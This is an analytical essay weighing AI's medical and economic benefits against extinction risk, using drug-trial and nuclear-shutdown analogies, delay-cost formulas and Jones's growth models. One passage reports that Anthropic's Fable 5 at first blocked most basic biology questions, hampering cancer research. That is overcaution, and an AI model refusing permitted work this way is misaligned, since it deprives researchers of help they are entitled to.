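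Other candidates have done worse. The software company Schrödinger halted its drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, IntuitionLabs reports. Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and Exscientia stopped a cancer programme when a competitor's data suggested the approach did not work well, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. Ordinary drug companies often have failures like these. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* concludes that compounds developed with AI get through trials at about the same rate as conventional ones, and that AI's main benefit may be speeding up the work before trials begin.

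### The disputed enzyme discovery

AI may also help much earlier, before anyone has a disease in mind. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) reports a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial system that modern gene editing relies on.

Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of them, which Anthropic narrowed to 20. One agent then noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic said such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

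A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

The dispute is partly about credit, but an estimate of benefits depends on what would have happened without Claude. If Mestre's group already had the finding, it would have become public anyway, and Claude sped that up by the time Mestre would have taken to publish. This is true even if the agents never drew on his work. The search is still good evidence that AI can do weeks of skilled analysis in a day.

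The result is much weaker evidence about medicine. Anthropic doesn't yet know what the system does, and outside scientists told Scripps News that the result was early and incremental. Biologists first noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987, and the first CRISPR-based medicine won approval in 2023. Doing the first few months of that work in a day would barely have shortened the 36-year wait, unless AI could also have sped up the later steps.

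### The forecast of a century in a decade

The best-known high forecast is in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade and perhaps cut cancer deaths by 95%. Emma Pierson recounts this forecast in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*.

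Critics of Amodei's forecast are right about AI's medical record so far, but that record is a poor test of the forecast. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) asks which diseases AI has cured in the two years since the forecast, and Marcus, in *F Cancer*, says AI was supposed to change the toll of cancer and so far hasn't. Amodei, however, was predicting what much stronger AI could do, and a drug that AI designed in 2024 would probably still be in trials.

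The most common objection is that trials are slow. In the discussion of *The costs of caution* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argues that medical progress is often not limited by the number of researchers. He gives the example of the covid vaccine, which scientists designed very quickly but then had to test, make and distribute. Someone replied that AI could still move medicine forward by a century.

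That reply is stronger than it sounds. Suppose people working without AI would find a particular cancer cure in 2100, and trials and approval take 12 years. Patients would get it in 2112. If AI finds the cure in 2030, patients get it in 2042, 70 years sooner. Trials and approval take 12 years in both cases, so they don't reduce the number of years gained, but they mean few of the benefits would arrive within Amodei's decade.

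Trials might also get shorter if the drugs were much better. A standard approximation for the number of patients needed in each group is

n ≈ 16/d²,

where d is the drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients differ from one another. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, and a powerful one with d = 0.8 needs 25. This helps only with showing that a drug works. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000, researchers need to treat about 3,000 people, however good the drug is.

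Biology is a harder obstacle than trials. Pierson, an AI researcher, notes that AI does best where it can generate unlimited data and experiment freely, as in chess, mathematics and coding. Data on cancer come from slow experiments and from patients, on whom researchers may not experiment freely. The hundreds of open mathematical problems that Townhall credits AI with resolving are therefore weak evidence of how soon it will cure cancer.

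Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* that more research need not mean more progress. Evidence from software supports them, since the amount of code rose far more than the number of finished programs. If AI proposes ten times as many drugs but hospitals can run only twice as many trials, most of the proposals will go untested.

Amodei's forecast is more believable about discoveries than about benefits to patients. Patients would benefit as much as he predicts only if trials became shorter, theories of disease improved and health systems could deliver the results, and there is little evidence that these things will happen.

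### A formula for yearly lives saved

The steps above reduce to a product:

lives saved per year = D × s × p × u.

D is the number of people who die each year from the conditions in question, and s is the share of those deaths that the treatment would prevent if every patient received it. The variable p is the probability that someone develops the treatment and gets it through trials, and u is uptake, the share of patients who receive it.

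An analyst can estimate p from past trial results. If each of ten candidates has an independent 7% chance of passing all three phases, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. But if all ten act on the same target and the theory behind it is wrong, they will all fail, and so will any other molecules AI designs for that target.

Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year. The inputs below are illustrative, except for the 95% in the high case, which comes from Amodei. Each case's weight is the probability that it is correct.

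| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year (D) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Share preventable (s) | 2% | 15% | 95% |
| Probability of success (p) | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Uptake (u) | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Lives saved per year | 40,000 | 375,000 | 3,990,000 |
| Weight | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Contribution to the average | 28,000 | 93,750 | 199,500 |

The probability-weighted average is about 321,000 lives saved a year, eight times the figure for the low case, which is the most likely outcome. The high case accounts for 62% of the average despite having only a 5% chance of being true. It is 14 times less likely than the low case but saves 100 times as many lives, so it adds about seven times as much to the average.

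This makes the average sensitive to the probability assigned to the high case. If that probability is 1%, with the low case's probability adjusted to compensate, the average falls to about 163,000. At 10%, it rises to about 519,000. An analyst can't determine from the trial record which probability is right, so publishing the three cases and their weights is more honest than publishing the average alone. And because the high case requires the most capable AI, anyone who counts its benefits has to count that AI's dangers too.

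The formula also treats all deaths alike. Somebody who survives cancer at 85 will probably die of something else within a few years, while somebody who survives it at 35 may gain 50 years of life. Counting years of life instead of lives would correct for this, but the estimate would then depend heavily on assumptions about future lifespans, such as the 1,400-year lifespan in Bostrom's work on delay.

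### Pierson's case for waiting

Pierson now hopes for delays, though she has unusually strong reasons to want fast progress. She carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Her mother has the same mutation and was diagnosed with breast cancer at 45. Surgeons removed Pierson's ovaries a few weeks before her essay appeared in June 2026, when she was 35. Amodei was once her mentor, and they shared the dream of using AI to detect cancer.

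The professor in AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026) takes this view partly because she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon enough to bet her life on it. She also thinks scientists haven't yet taken full advantage of existing AI, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. She would welcome more powerful AI if cancer cures were its only result, but she thinks it is arriving too quickly for society to handle its other effects. She would wait longer for medical gains if that gave people more time to deal with surveillance, war, and threats to jobs and equality.

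Pierson's main example is the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic feared that people would use the model to develop biological weapons, so at first it blocked answers to most basic questions about biology. This made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker, earlier models. Pierson takes this as a sign that institutions aren't ready. The example also suggests that hurrying can set back medical research, because a company with more time might have found a way to block help with weapons and still answer cancer researchers.

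Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, goes further than Pierson. She argues that even curing disease would not be worth a permanent loss of purpose and control for most people. Many would agree, but few restrictions present that choice. Usually, a restriction would delay a cure in exchange for a somewhat lower chance of such a loss, so the decision depends partly on the probabilities.

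Townhall calls for AI companies to keep going but to spend at least 75% of their computing power on serving users, instead of on AI that builds its own successors. It also calls for a federal programme, the Genesis Mission, to cure cancer before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. That deadline isn't realistic, since a cancer drug that entered phase I today would, on average, finish its trials in the late 2030s. The proposal to redirect computing power is more promising, and it is compatible with much of what Pierson wants, because it would slow the race towards stronger AI while using more of the existing AI to work on disease.

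Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer* presents an argument Pierson has to answer, that if superintelligent AI can cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is letting people die. The physician Emilia Javorsky, interviewed there, rejects the premise and calls the cure a false promise used to justify a dangerous race. Pierson doesn't need to reject it, because she can grant that a delay might lead to deaths, including her own, and still think it worthwhile. But she can accept that risk only for herself. A slowdown would also apply to a patient whose cancer has already spread, who might reasonably refuse the risk.

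## Working out what a restriction would forfeit

A slowdown harms a cancer patient only if it holds back something that would have reached her. Most estimates of AI's benefits cover the current or potential value of AI as a whole. Few proposed restrictions would eliminate all of that value, so these estimates overstate what most restrictions would forfeit.

### What people would still have

Even the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, one of the strictest proposals, would let people keep using existing models. To estimate how much benefit a rule would preserve, an analyst needs to know whether it covers running models or only training them, whether companies may update existing models, and how much of the forecast benefit would come from people making better use of those models. Updates matter more as time passes. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, each took about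 4 or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, above the treaty's limit of 10²⁴. People could keep running both, but nobody could train a replacement on the same scale, so the AI they relied on would slowly go out of date.

The treaty also exempts AI built for one application, such as driving a car, so the loss depends partly on whether a benefit comes from a specialised system or a general one. AlphaFold would presumably qualify for the exemption. The agents that searched a DNA database for Anthropic ran on a general model, so scientists could repeat that search but not with a much better model. It also matters who grants the exemption and how quickly, since even an exempt tool would be delayed while it waited for its certificate. The treaty would also hinder some research, because it forbids keeping more computing power outside monitored facilities than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide (about $500,000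 worth in 2025), and a university's cancer lab might well own more than that.

The loss also depends on other countries' progress. Scher and colleagues think China would catch up about six months into an American pause. If Americans could use the Chinese models, a one-year pause would make them wait only six months for the next advance. If both countries paused, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. An analyst should therefore ask how far behind the other countries are, whether they can keep up their pace with no leader to copy, and whether people at home could use what they build.

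This leakage means users forfeit less under a restriction, but the dangers arrive early along with the benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that the work may also shift to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. The companies that paused would lose business even if their customers were little affected.

Developers also delay work voluntarily. Anthropic had already put off some training by at least six weeks, so a law imposing a 60-day wait on that training would add at most 18 days.

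### The cost of a delay

Suppose AI would produce benefits worth b(t) at time t, and the discount rate is r. The whole stream of benefits is worth

V = ∫₀^∞ b(t) e^(−rt) dt

today. If a pause moves the whole stream back by D years, a benefit that would have arrived at time t arrives at t + D, and its discount factor becomes e^(−r(t+D)), which is e^(−rt) × e^(−rD). The second factor is the same for every benefit, so the delayed stream is worth Ve^(−rD). The delay cost is the difference:

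loss = V(1 − e^(−rD)).

At a 3% rate, a one-year delay forfeits 1 − e^(−0.03), or 2.96%, of V. The table shows the share of V lost for other delays and rates.

| Length of delay | r = 1% | r = 3% | r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| One year | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| Five years | 4.9% | 13.9% | 22.1% |
| Ten years | 9.5% | 25.9% | 39.3% |
| Thirty years | 25.9% | 59.3% | 77.7% |

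V should include only the benefits that the restriction holds back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all AI is worth $20 trillion. Existing models account for $8 trillion and exempt tools for $3 trillion, so V is $9 trillion. At a 3% discount rate, a one-year pause costs $266 billion. If foreign developers supply those benefits after six months, the pause costs $134 billion, less than 1% of the $20 trillion total.

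In the table, a delay forfeits a smaller share of V when the discount rate is lower, but V itself is larger at lower rates. If the benefits are a constant b per year, V is b/r, and a one-year delay forfeits about b, or one year of benefits, at any of these rates. If the benefits start at b and grow by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 3%, V is 100b and a one-year delay forfeits nearly 3b, because it also postpones all the later growth.

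That calculation assumes progress never catches up, but it might, because researchers could keep improving chips and algorithms during the pause. When the pause ended, AI could jump to where it would have been without it, and the loss in the growing case would fall from 3b to about b. Bostrom points out that such a jump may be riskier than steady progress, so a pause that forfeits little for this reason may also provide little protection.

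Catching up later doesn't help people who died in the meantime. In the middle case for cancer, AI eventually saves 375,000 lives a year. If that benefit depends on models a pause would hold back, and the pause delays it by a year, about 375,000 people die who would have lived. A 3% loss can sound trivial if it isn't also stated in deaths.

The formula also omits the cost of enforcing a restriction, any recession the restriction causes, and dangers from existing AI that a stronger system could have helped people defend against.

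### The chance that a pause never ends

A permanent ban costs all of V, which at 3% is about 34 times the cost of a one-year pause. A small chance that the pause becomes permanent therefore matters a lot. If q is that chance, the expected loss is

V[(1 − q)(1 − e^(−rD)) + q].

If a one-year pause has a 3% chance of becoming permanent (q = 3%), the expected loss is 0.97 × 2.96% + 3%, or 5.9% of V, about twice the loss if the pause were certain to end on time. With q at 10%, the expected loss is 12.7%. A 10% chance that the pause lasts ten years instead of one gives an expected loss of 5.3%, nearly as much as a 3% chance that it never ends.

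Nobody has a good estimate of q. Bostrom fears that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban without anyone choosing it, and he describes two ways this could happen. The first is procrastination. Leaders might think "not today" each time the date for launching superintelligence arrives, as a swimmer might keep putting off getting into cold water. The second is a series of reasonable delays. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may each have good reason to wait a few decades, and their successors will then have the same reason.

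The conditions for ending a restriction could also be too hard to meet. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restriction they propose once alignment researchers have had years of success and experts agree that the methods work. They add that leaders may want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. Experts might never agree, and a country that preferred to keep the restriction could always argue that one of these problems remained.

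On the other side, the pressure to resume would be strong. Bostrom himself thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay. A company that pauses alone has good reason to start again when a rival catches up. A permanent ban would also get harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues cite a trend that cuts the computation needed to train a model of given ability by a factor of three each year. If it continued for ten years, training that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take less than 2 × 10¹⁹, which one good graphics card could do in days. Their treaty restricts research to prevent this, but they still worry that it could fail too soon.

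How long a restriction lasts depends mainly on enforcement, since it won't last long if rivals can escape it but might if nobody can. For a one-year pause in the United States alone, 3% is probably too high. For a tightly enforced global treaty with no end date, it is probably too low, and any estimate that treats the treaty as effective should include the extra loss.

### Drugs that came late or never came

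Economists have counted forgone benefits before, most extensively in drug regulation. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove to the FDA that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and removed a 180-day limit on the agency's decision. Peltzman (1973) asked in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* whether patients had gained from these changes.

He first built a counterfactual by fitting an equation to data from 1948 to 1962 that related the number of new drugs to the size of the market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already invented. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, close to the 41.5 a year that companies had introduced from 1951 to 1962. They actually introduced 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. An equation fitted to 15 years of data could easily miss some other cause of the drop, such as chemists running out of easy discoveries. Britain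 provides a useful check, because chemists there would have run out too. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

Next, Peltzman estimated what the missing drugs were worth. From prices and sales he drew a demand curve for new drugs and measured the consumer surplus, which is the triangle between the curve and the price. Before the law, new drugs cost 1.199 times as much as older ones, buyers would have given them up entirely at 1.872 times, and they took 12.59% of a market worth $1.22 billion:

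½ × (1.872 − 1.199) × 0.1259 × $1.22 billion ≈ $52 million a year.

After the law, the figure was $10 million, so each year's new drugs brought patients $42 million a year less than before. Those drugs stay useful for a long time, so he treated the loss as permanent and discounted it at 10%, which gives a loss of $420 million for every year the law was in force.

The law was meant to stop people wasting money on drugs that did not work, so he had to subtract that saving. He reasoned that doctors would stop prescribing useless drugs within a few years. Drugs from before 1962 had kept almost all of their sales after four years, so he put the waste at only $0.4 million in a drug's first year. He estimated the net loss at $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions. He warned readers to treat these numbers as orders of magnitude.

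Peltzman's result is narrower than people often make it. He left drug safety for a separate study, so he weighed lost innovation against wasted money and left out any injuries the law prevented. The economist Tomas Philipson did include safety when he studied later laws that made companies pay fees in return for faster reviews. The faster reviews brought gains of $18 billion to $31 billion, against a loss from less safe drugs of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, so even the lowest gain slightly exceeds the highest loss.

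Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, argues that an estimate of what patients lose while waiting for a drug's approval is incomplete unless it counts those who turn to unsafe or useless treatments outside the FDA's control in the meantime. Similarly, someone who can't get a carefully tested AI model might use an untested one from elsewhere.

Drug approval is a good comparison for conditions on release, because in both cases a company must show that a finished product is acceptable before selling it. It also shows how slow such a process can become. According to a 1985 article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, drug development times grew from a couple of years to most of a decade. But a drug can be tried on a few hundred people without endangering everyone else, and nobody can be sure of that with a model that might escape its builders' control. Economists also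 lack a demand curve for superintelligence, whereas Peltzman had sales figures for the kind of product the law held back.

### Nuclear plants closed after Fukushima

The nuclear cases look more like the argument about AI, because people gave up a steady benefit to avoid a small chance of disaster. After the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, Germany shut nearly half of its reactors and scheduled the rest for closure. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) used hourly power plant data and machine learning to estimate how the electricity system would have run with the reactors open. It found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and it put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

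Jarvis and colleagues had given a higher figure in 2019, about $12 billion a year. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes that version's estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year. Those deaths made up over 70% of the cost, or at least $7.6 million each, so the total depends heavily on the value of a statistical life. It also depends on the model of what would have happened otherwise. The drop from the first version to the published one suggests that such estimates are not very firm.

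According to Jarvis and colleagues, officials could have justified the closures only by greatly overestimating the risk or cost of an accident. By a rough calculation, if an accident cost €500 billion (a figure chosen only for illustration), closing the plants would pay for itself only if it prevented at least one accident every 63 to 167 years.

Japan stopped all of its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Shutdown of nuclear after Fukushima caused more deaths than the accident itself* (2019). *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) compared deaths at different temperatures and electricity prices, and found that when prices rose, people used less energy and more of them died in very cold weather. A research brief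 for the Cato Institute reports at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities, which hold 28% of the population. If the rest of the country was similar, the national figure would be about 4,600, not counting deaths from pollution caused by the replacement fuels.

In an earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell and colleagues concluded that stopping the reactors had killed more people than the accident. That doesn't settle whether Japan was wrong to stop them, because doing so could not save people the accident had already killed. The relevant comparison is between the 1,280 deaths and the number of people who would have died in future accidents if the reactors had kept running.

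The case is also evidence about whether temporary halts end. Japan never banned nuclear power, and in 2015 it began restarting reactors under new safety rules, but many have stayed shut.

The nuclear shutdowns in Germany and Japan differ from restrictions on AI in two large ways. Engineers could estimate the chance of a reactor accident from decades of operating records, and nobody has such records for superintelligence. The two countries also switched off reactors that people were relying on, while a pause in training new models would not take away anything already in use.

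### Why the victims of delay are hard to find

Parents can often name the drug that injured their child, but parents whose child died because a drug came five years late usually don't know it could have come sooner. If no company ever developed the drug, it has no name. When the price of electricity contributes to a death in Japan, the death certificate doesn't list it as the cause. Researchers can detect these deaths only by comparing the number that happened with the number a model predicts would have happened if the drug had been available or electricity had been cheaper.

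People rarely blame regulators for deaths caused by delaying a cure, which gives regulators a reason to be too cautious. AI is a little different, because some of the richest companies in the world have an interest in publicising the cures that a restriction would delay. Their publicity makes the benefits more visible, but it doesn't make their estimates of those benefits more accurate.

### When people acted too late

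Other cases support caution, so these drug and nuclear studies alone don't show that it usually does more harm than good. Companies in dozens of countries sold thalidomide as a sedative from 1957, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies before they withdrew it. Peltzman notes that the FDA had kept it off the American market under the older law, which required proof only of safety. Thalidomide is thus strong evidence for checking safety before sale, but much weaker evidence for the efficacy rule that Congress passed in response.

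Warnings about leaded petrol came almost at once. American refiners began adding lead in 1923, workers who made the additive died of poisoning in 1924, and doctors warned at a government conference in 1925 that the public could suffer slow harm. Sales resumed anyway, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, did not stop until 2021. British factory inspectors reported the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999.

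The people harmed by lead and asbestos are as hard to identify as the people harmed by delay. Nobody can say which children would have done better at school without lead in the air. Asbestos cancers typically appear decades after exposure, so an early assessment would have counted the fireproof buildings and missed most of the deaths. Discounting makes this worse, because at 3% a year, a death 30 years from now counts only 41% as much as a death today.

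Lead and asbestos are good analogies for slow harms from AI, such as lost skills or dependence on chatbots. Once a product is in every car or school, people come to depend on it, and its makers have the money to dispute evidence of harm for a long time. Thalidomide is more like an AI model with a dangerous flaw that shows up soon after release.

These cases can't show how often caution is worthwhile, because people remember them for having turned out badly, through either too much caution or too little. They are also poor guides to the worst risk from AI. After thalidomide, lead and asbestos did terrible harm, the survivors could study what had gone wrong and change the law, but nobody could do so after an existential catastrophe.

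## Comparing economic growth with the risk of extinction

Before people build powerful AI, they have to decide how large a risk of extinction to accept in exchange for greater wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones worked out what standard economics implies about this choice. An economics journal published the final version in 2024.

### When to switch the AI off

Suppose people can run an AI for as many years as they like and then switch it off permanently. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g each year, and each year the AI kills everyone with probability δ. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). To simplify the maths, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that the survivors consume c forever.

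A planner who cares about everyone chooses T to maximise expected welfare:

W = e^(−δT) × N × u(c)/ρ.

N is the number of people, u(c) is the utility, or well-being, a person gets from a year of consuming c, and ρ is the discount rate. Dividing a yearly amount by ρ gives the present value of receiving it forever. Death is assigned a utility of zero.

Another year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g. This adds g × c × u′(c) to each person's yearly utility, where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. The same year also brings a probability δ of losing everything, which costs δ × u(c). N and ρ affect both sides equally, so they cancel out, and the planner should keep the AI running as long as

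δ × u(c) < g × c × u′(c).

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives Jones's rule:

v(c) < g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(c × u′(c)).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about six for the average American. If a 40-year-old has 40 years left and a statistical life worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, which is about six times average annual consumption of about $40,000.

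Suppose g is 10% and δ is 1%. The planner should switch the AI on, because g/δ is 10, which is more than six. The first year of AI adds 10% to consumption and brings a 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption, so the expected loss is 6% of consumption. If δ is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and the planner should never start. With g at 10%, the break-even δ is 10%/6, or about 1.67% a year.

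### Why even infinite income is worth only a limited risk

As people get richer, v(c) rises, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from each extra dollar. How long the AI should run depends on how quickly this happens. Economists describe the speed with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic:

u(c) = ū + log c.

If γ is larger,

u(c) = ū − c^(1−γ)/(γ − 1).

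Jones sets today's consumption at 1 and chooses the constant ū so that v is six today.

With logarithmic utility, v(c) = 6 + log c. This reaches 10 when log c is 4, meaning consumption has grown 55-fold. At 10% growth a year, that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

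| | Growth in consumption before stopping (δ = 1%) | Years of AI (δ = 1%) | Total risk of extinction (δ = 1%) | Years of AI (δ = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (logarithmic) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% | 0 |
| γ = 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| γ = 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount, 0.69, however rich people already are. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, so the first doubling adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. Utility is 6 today (c = 1) and can never reach 7. Even infinite income would make life only one-sixth better than it is now, so a planner should accept an extinction risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or 14%, to get it. Jones remarks in his slides on the subject that people need more years to enjoy what they have, not a fourth flat-screen television.

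The 4% is a better guide than the 33%, because the logarithmic curve seems wrong for a decision like this. That curve implies that an average person would accept a 40% chance of dying tonight to become 55 times richer, and few people would. Jones also finds it unappealing that anyone with logarithmic utility should accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite income, and he notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1.

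The upper limit on utility may not be fixed, because new inventions could raise it. A thousand years ago, no amount of money could buy antibiotics. AI might likewise create things that no one can buy today, and the most valuable would probably be a longer life.

### Why longer life is the exception

In Jones's second model, the AI carries a single risk of extinction at the moment people deploy it, and he calculates the largest risk worth taking. If U₀ is welfare without AI and U₁ is welfare with AI that goes well, this cutoff is

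δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

With γ = 2 and his other inputs, welfare is

U = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g),

where m is the yearly death rate from ordinary causes. Without AI, Jones assumes that m is 1% and g is 2%, so U₀ is 325. An AI that raises growth to 10% gives 341.7, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If the AI also halves the death rate, welfare rises to 458 and the cutoff to 29%.

| Largest one-off risk worth taking | γ = 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
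|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite income at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the deaths | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite income and half the deaths | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

For γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite income raises the cutoff by only about two percentage points, whereas halving the death rate raises it by 24. At the same γ, an AI that halved the death rate but did not increase growth would still justify an extinction risk of about 26%. Extra money adds little utility for someone who already has plenty, but an extra year of life adds a full year's worth. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as being in the same units, because dying of cancer and being killed by AI are both deaths for the person concerned.

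This result depends on a much bigger medical advance than "halving the death rate" suggests. Jones gives everyone the same 1% chance of dying each year, whatever their age, so halving it raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In reality, an adult's yearly risk of death roughly doubles every eight years, so halving it at every age would add only about eight years of life. In Jones's simpler example, everyone lives for a fixed time and the planner doesn't discount the future. Doubling the length of life then justifies an extinction risk of up to 50%, but raising it from 80 years to 88 would justify only 1 − 80/88, or about 9%.

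The cutoffs of 25% or more therefore apply to an AI that greatly slows ageing, and cures for particular diseases would justify much less risk. In the middle case for cancer described earlier, AI prevents 375,000 of the roughly 60 million deaths worldwide each year. That would lower the death rate by about 0.6%, which justifies an extinction risk of only about 0.3% even in Jones's second model.

Caring more about the distant future can either lower or raise the extinction risk worth accepting. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the γ = 2 cutoff for infinite income falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if the AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. With fewer deaths and an unchanged birth rate, the population grows faster forever, so the result depends heavily on how much moral weight those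 future people get.

### Why poorer people may accept more risk

An extra $1,000 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so they would make different choices under Jones's rule. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 times their own annual consumption to someone who consumes half the average, and 13 times to someone who consumes twice the average. If δ is 2%, the average person would never switch the AI on, but the poorer person would run it for 5.4 years and accept a 10% chance of extinction. If δ is 1%, the average person would run it for 4.5 years, and the richer person would never switch it on.

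SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* reports that Jones infers poorer countries may tolerate more risk from AI than rich ones. This holds only if the growth reaches them, because if most of the gains go to people who are already rich, the poor bear the same risk of extinction for much less benefit. Jones also points out that the people building AI may be unusually willing to gamble, and everyone else would share the consequences.

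### Invented risks and generous growth

Jones's result is extremely sensitive to the yearly risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility, the planner runs the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1%, for less than seven years if it is 1.5%, and not at all if it is 2%. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely, and Jones calls his own figures of 1% and 2% "completely made up".

The second model avoids this problem by calculating a cutoff, which readers can compare with their own estimate of the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If γ is 2 or 3, either risk is too high to accept for 10% growth alone, but well below the cutoff for an AI that also doubles the human lifespan. So two people who agree about the risk can still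 disagree about whether to go ahead, if only one expects AI to slow ageing.

Jones also chose a generous growth rate, 10%, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. A lower rate would reduce the break-even risk proportionally. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI adds about 2.1 percentage points a year to productivity. If AI added only that much to growth, the break-even risk would be about 0.35% a year.

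More recently, Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argued that "weak links", the steps in a process that AI can't yet do, will delay the largest gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws the same conclusion from his essay. Weak links may also bring the dangers forward, because someone who uses AI to hack a virology lab needs to find only one weakness. If the risks come before the benefits, a model in which both arrive at once overstates the value of running the AI.

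Jones also assumes that stopping is perfectly safe, which makes running the AI look worse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that if dangerous technologies already exist, further progress can reduce the total risk. It can produce technical solutions sooner, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. If stopping left a 1% chance of extinction from some other cause, and AI would have removed that risk, the cutoff would rise from 4.9% to 5.8%.

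Finally, Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. For this reason, a commenter in the discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objects that the paper "massively overvalues options that risk extinction." If extinction is worse, the cutoffs should be lower.

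### Pausing to make AI safer

Jones's planner can only run the AI or stop it. Tom Houlden's post *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extends Jones's paper by also letting the planner pause while researchers make the AI safer.

He first let the economy grow by 2% a year without AI, whereas in Jones's first model it doesn't grow without AI. This weakens the case for AI, because people would get some of the growth anyway. In the nearly logarithmic case, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15.

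He then tested a six-month pause before deploying an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. He assumed that the pause would cut the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raised welfare only when extra income lost its value slowly and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. The largest gain was 3.27%, and the losses were around 0.4%. When extra income loses its value quickly (a high γ), the planner runs the AI only briefly, so a slightly lower yearly risk prevents few expected deaths.

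Houlden also let the planner choose how long to pause, as Bostrom's later timing model does. Houlden assumed that each year of waiting lowers the yearly risk by 10% or 20%. At 10%, a five-year pause cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause cuts it to 0.27%. He originally found that a pause was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and either the discount rate was low or extra income kept most of its value.

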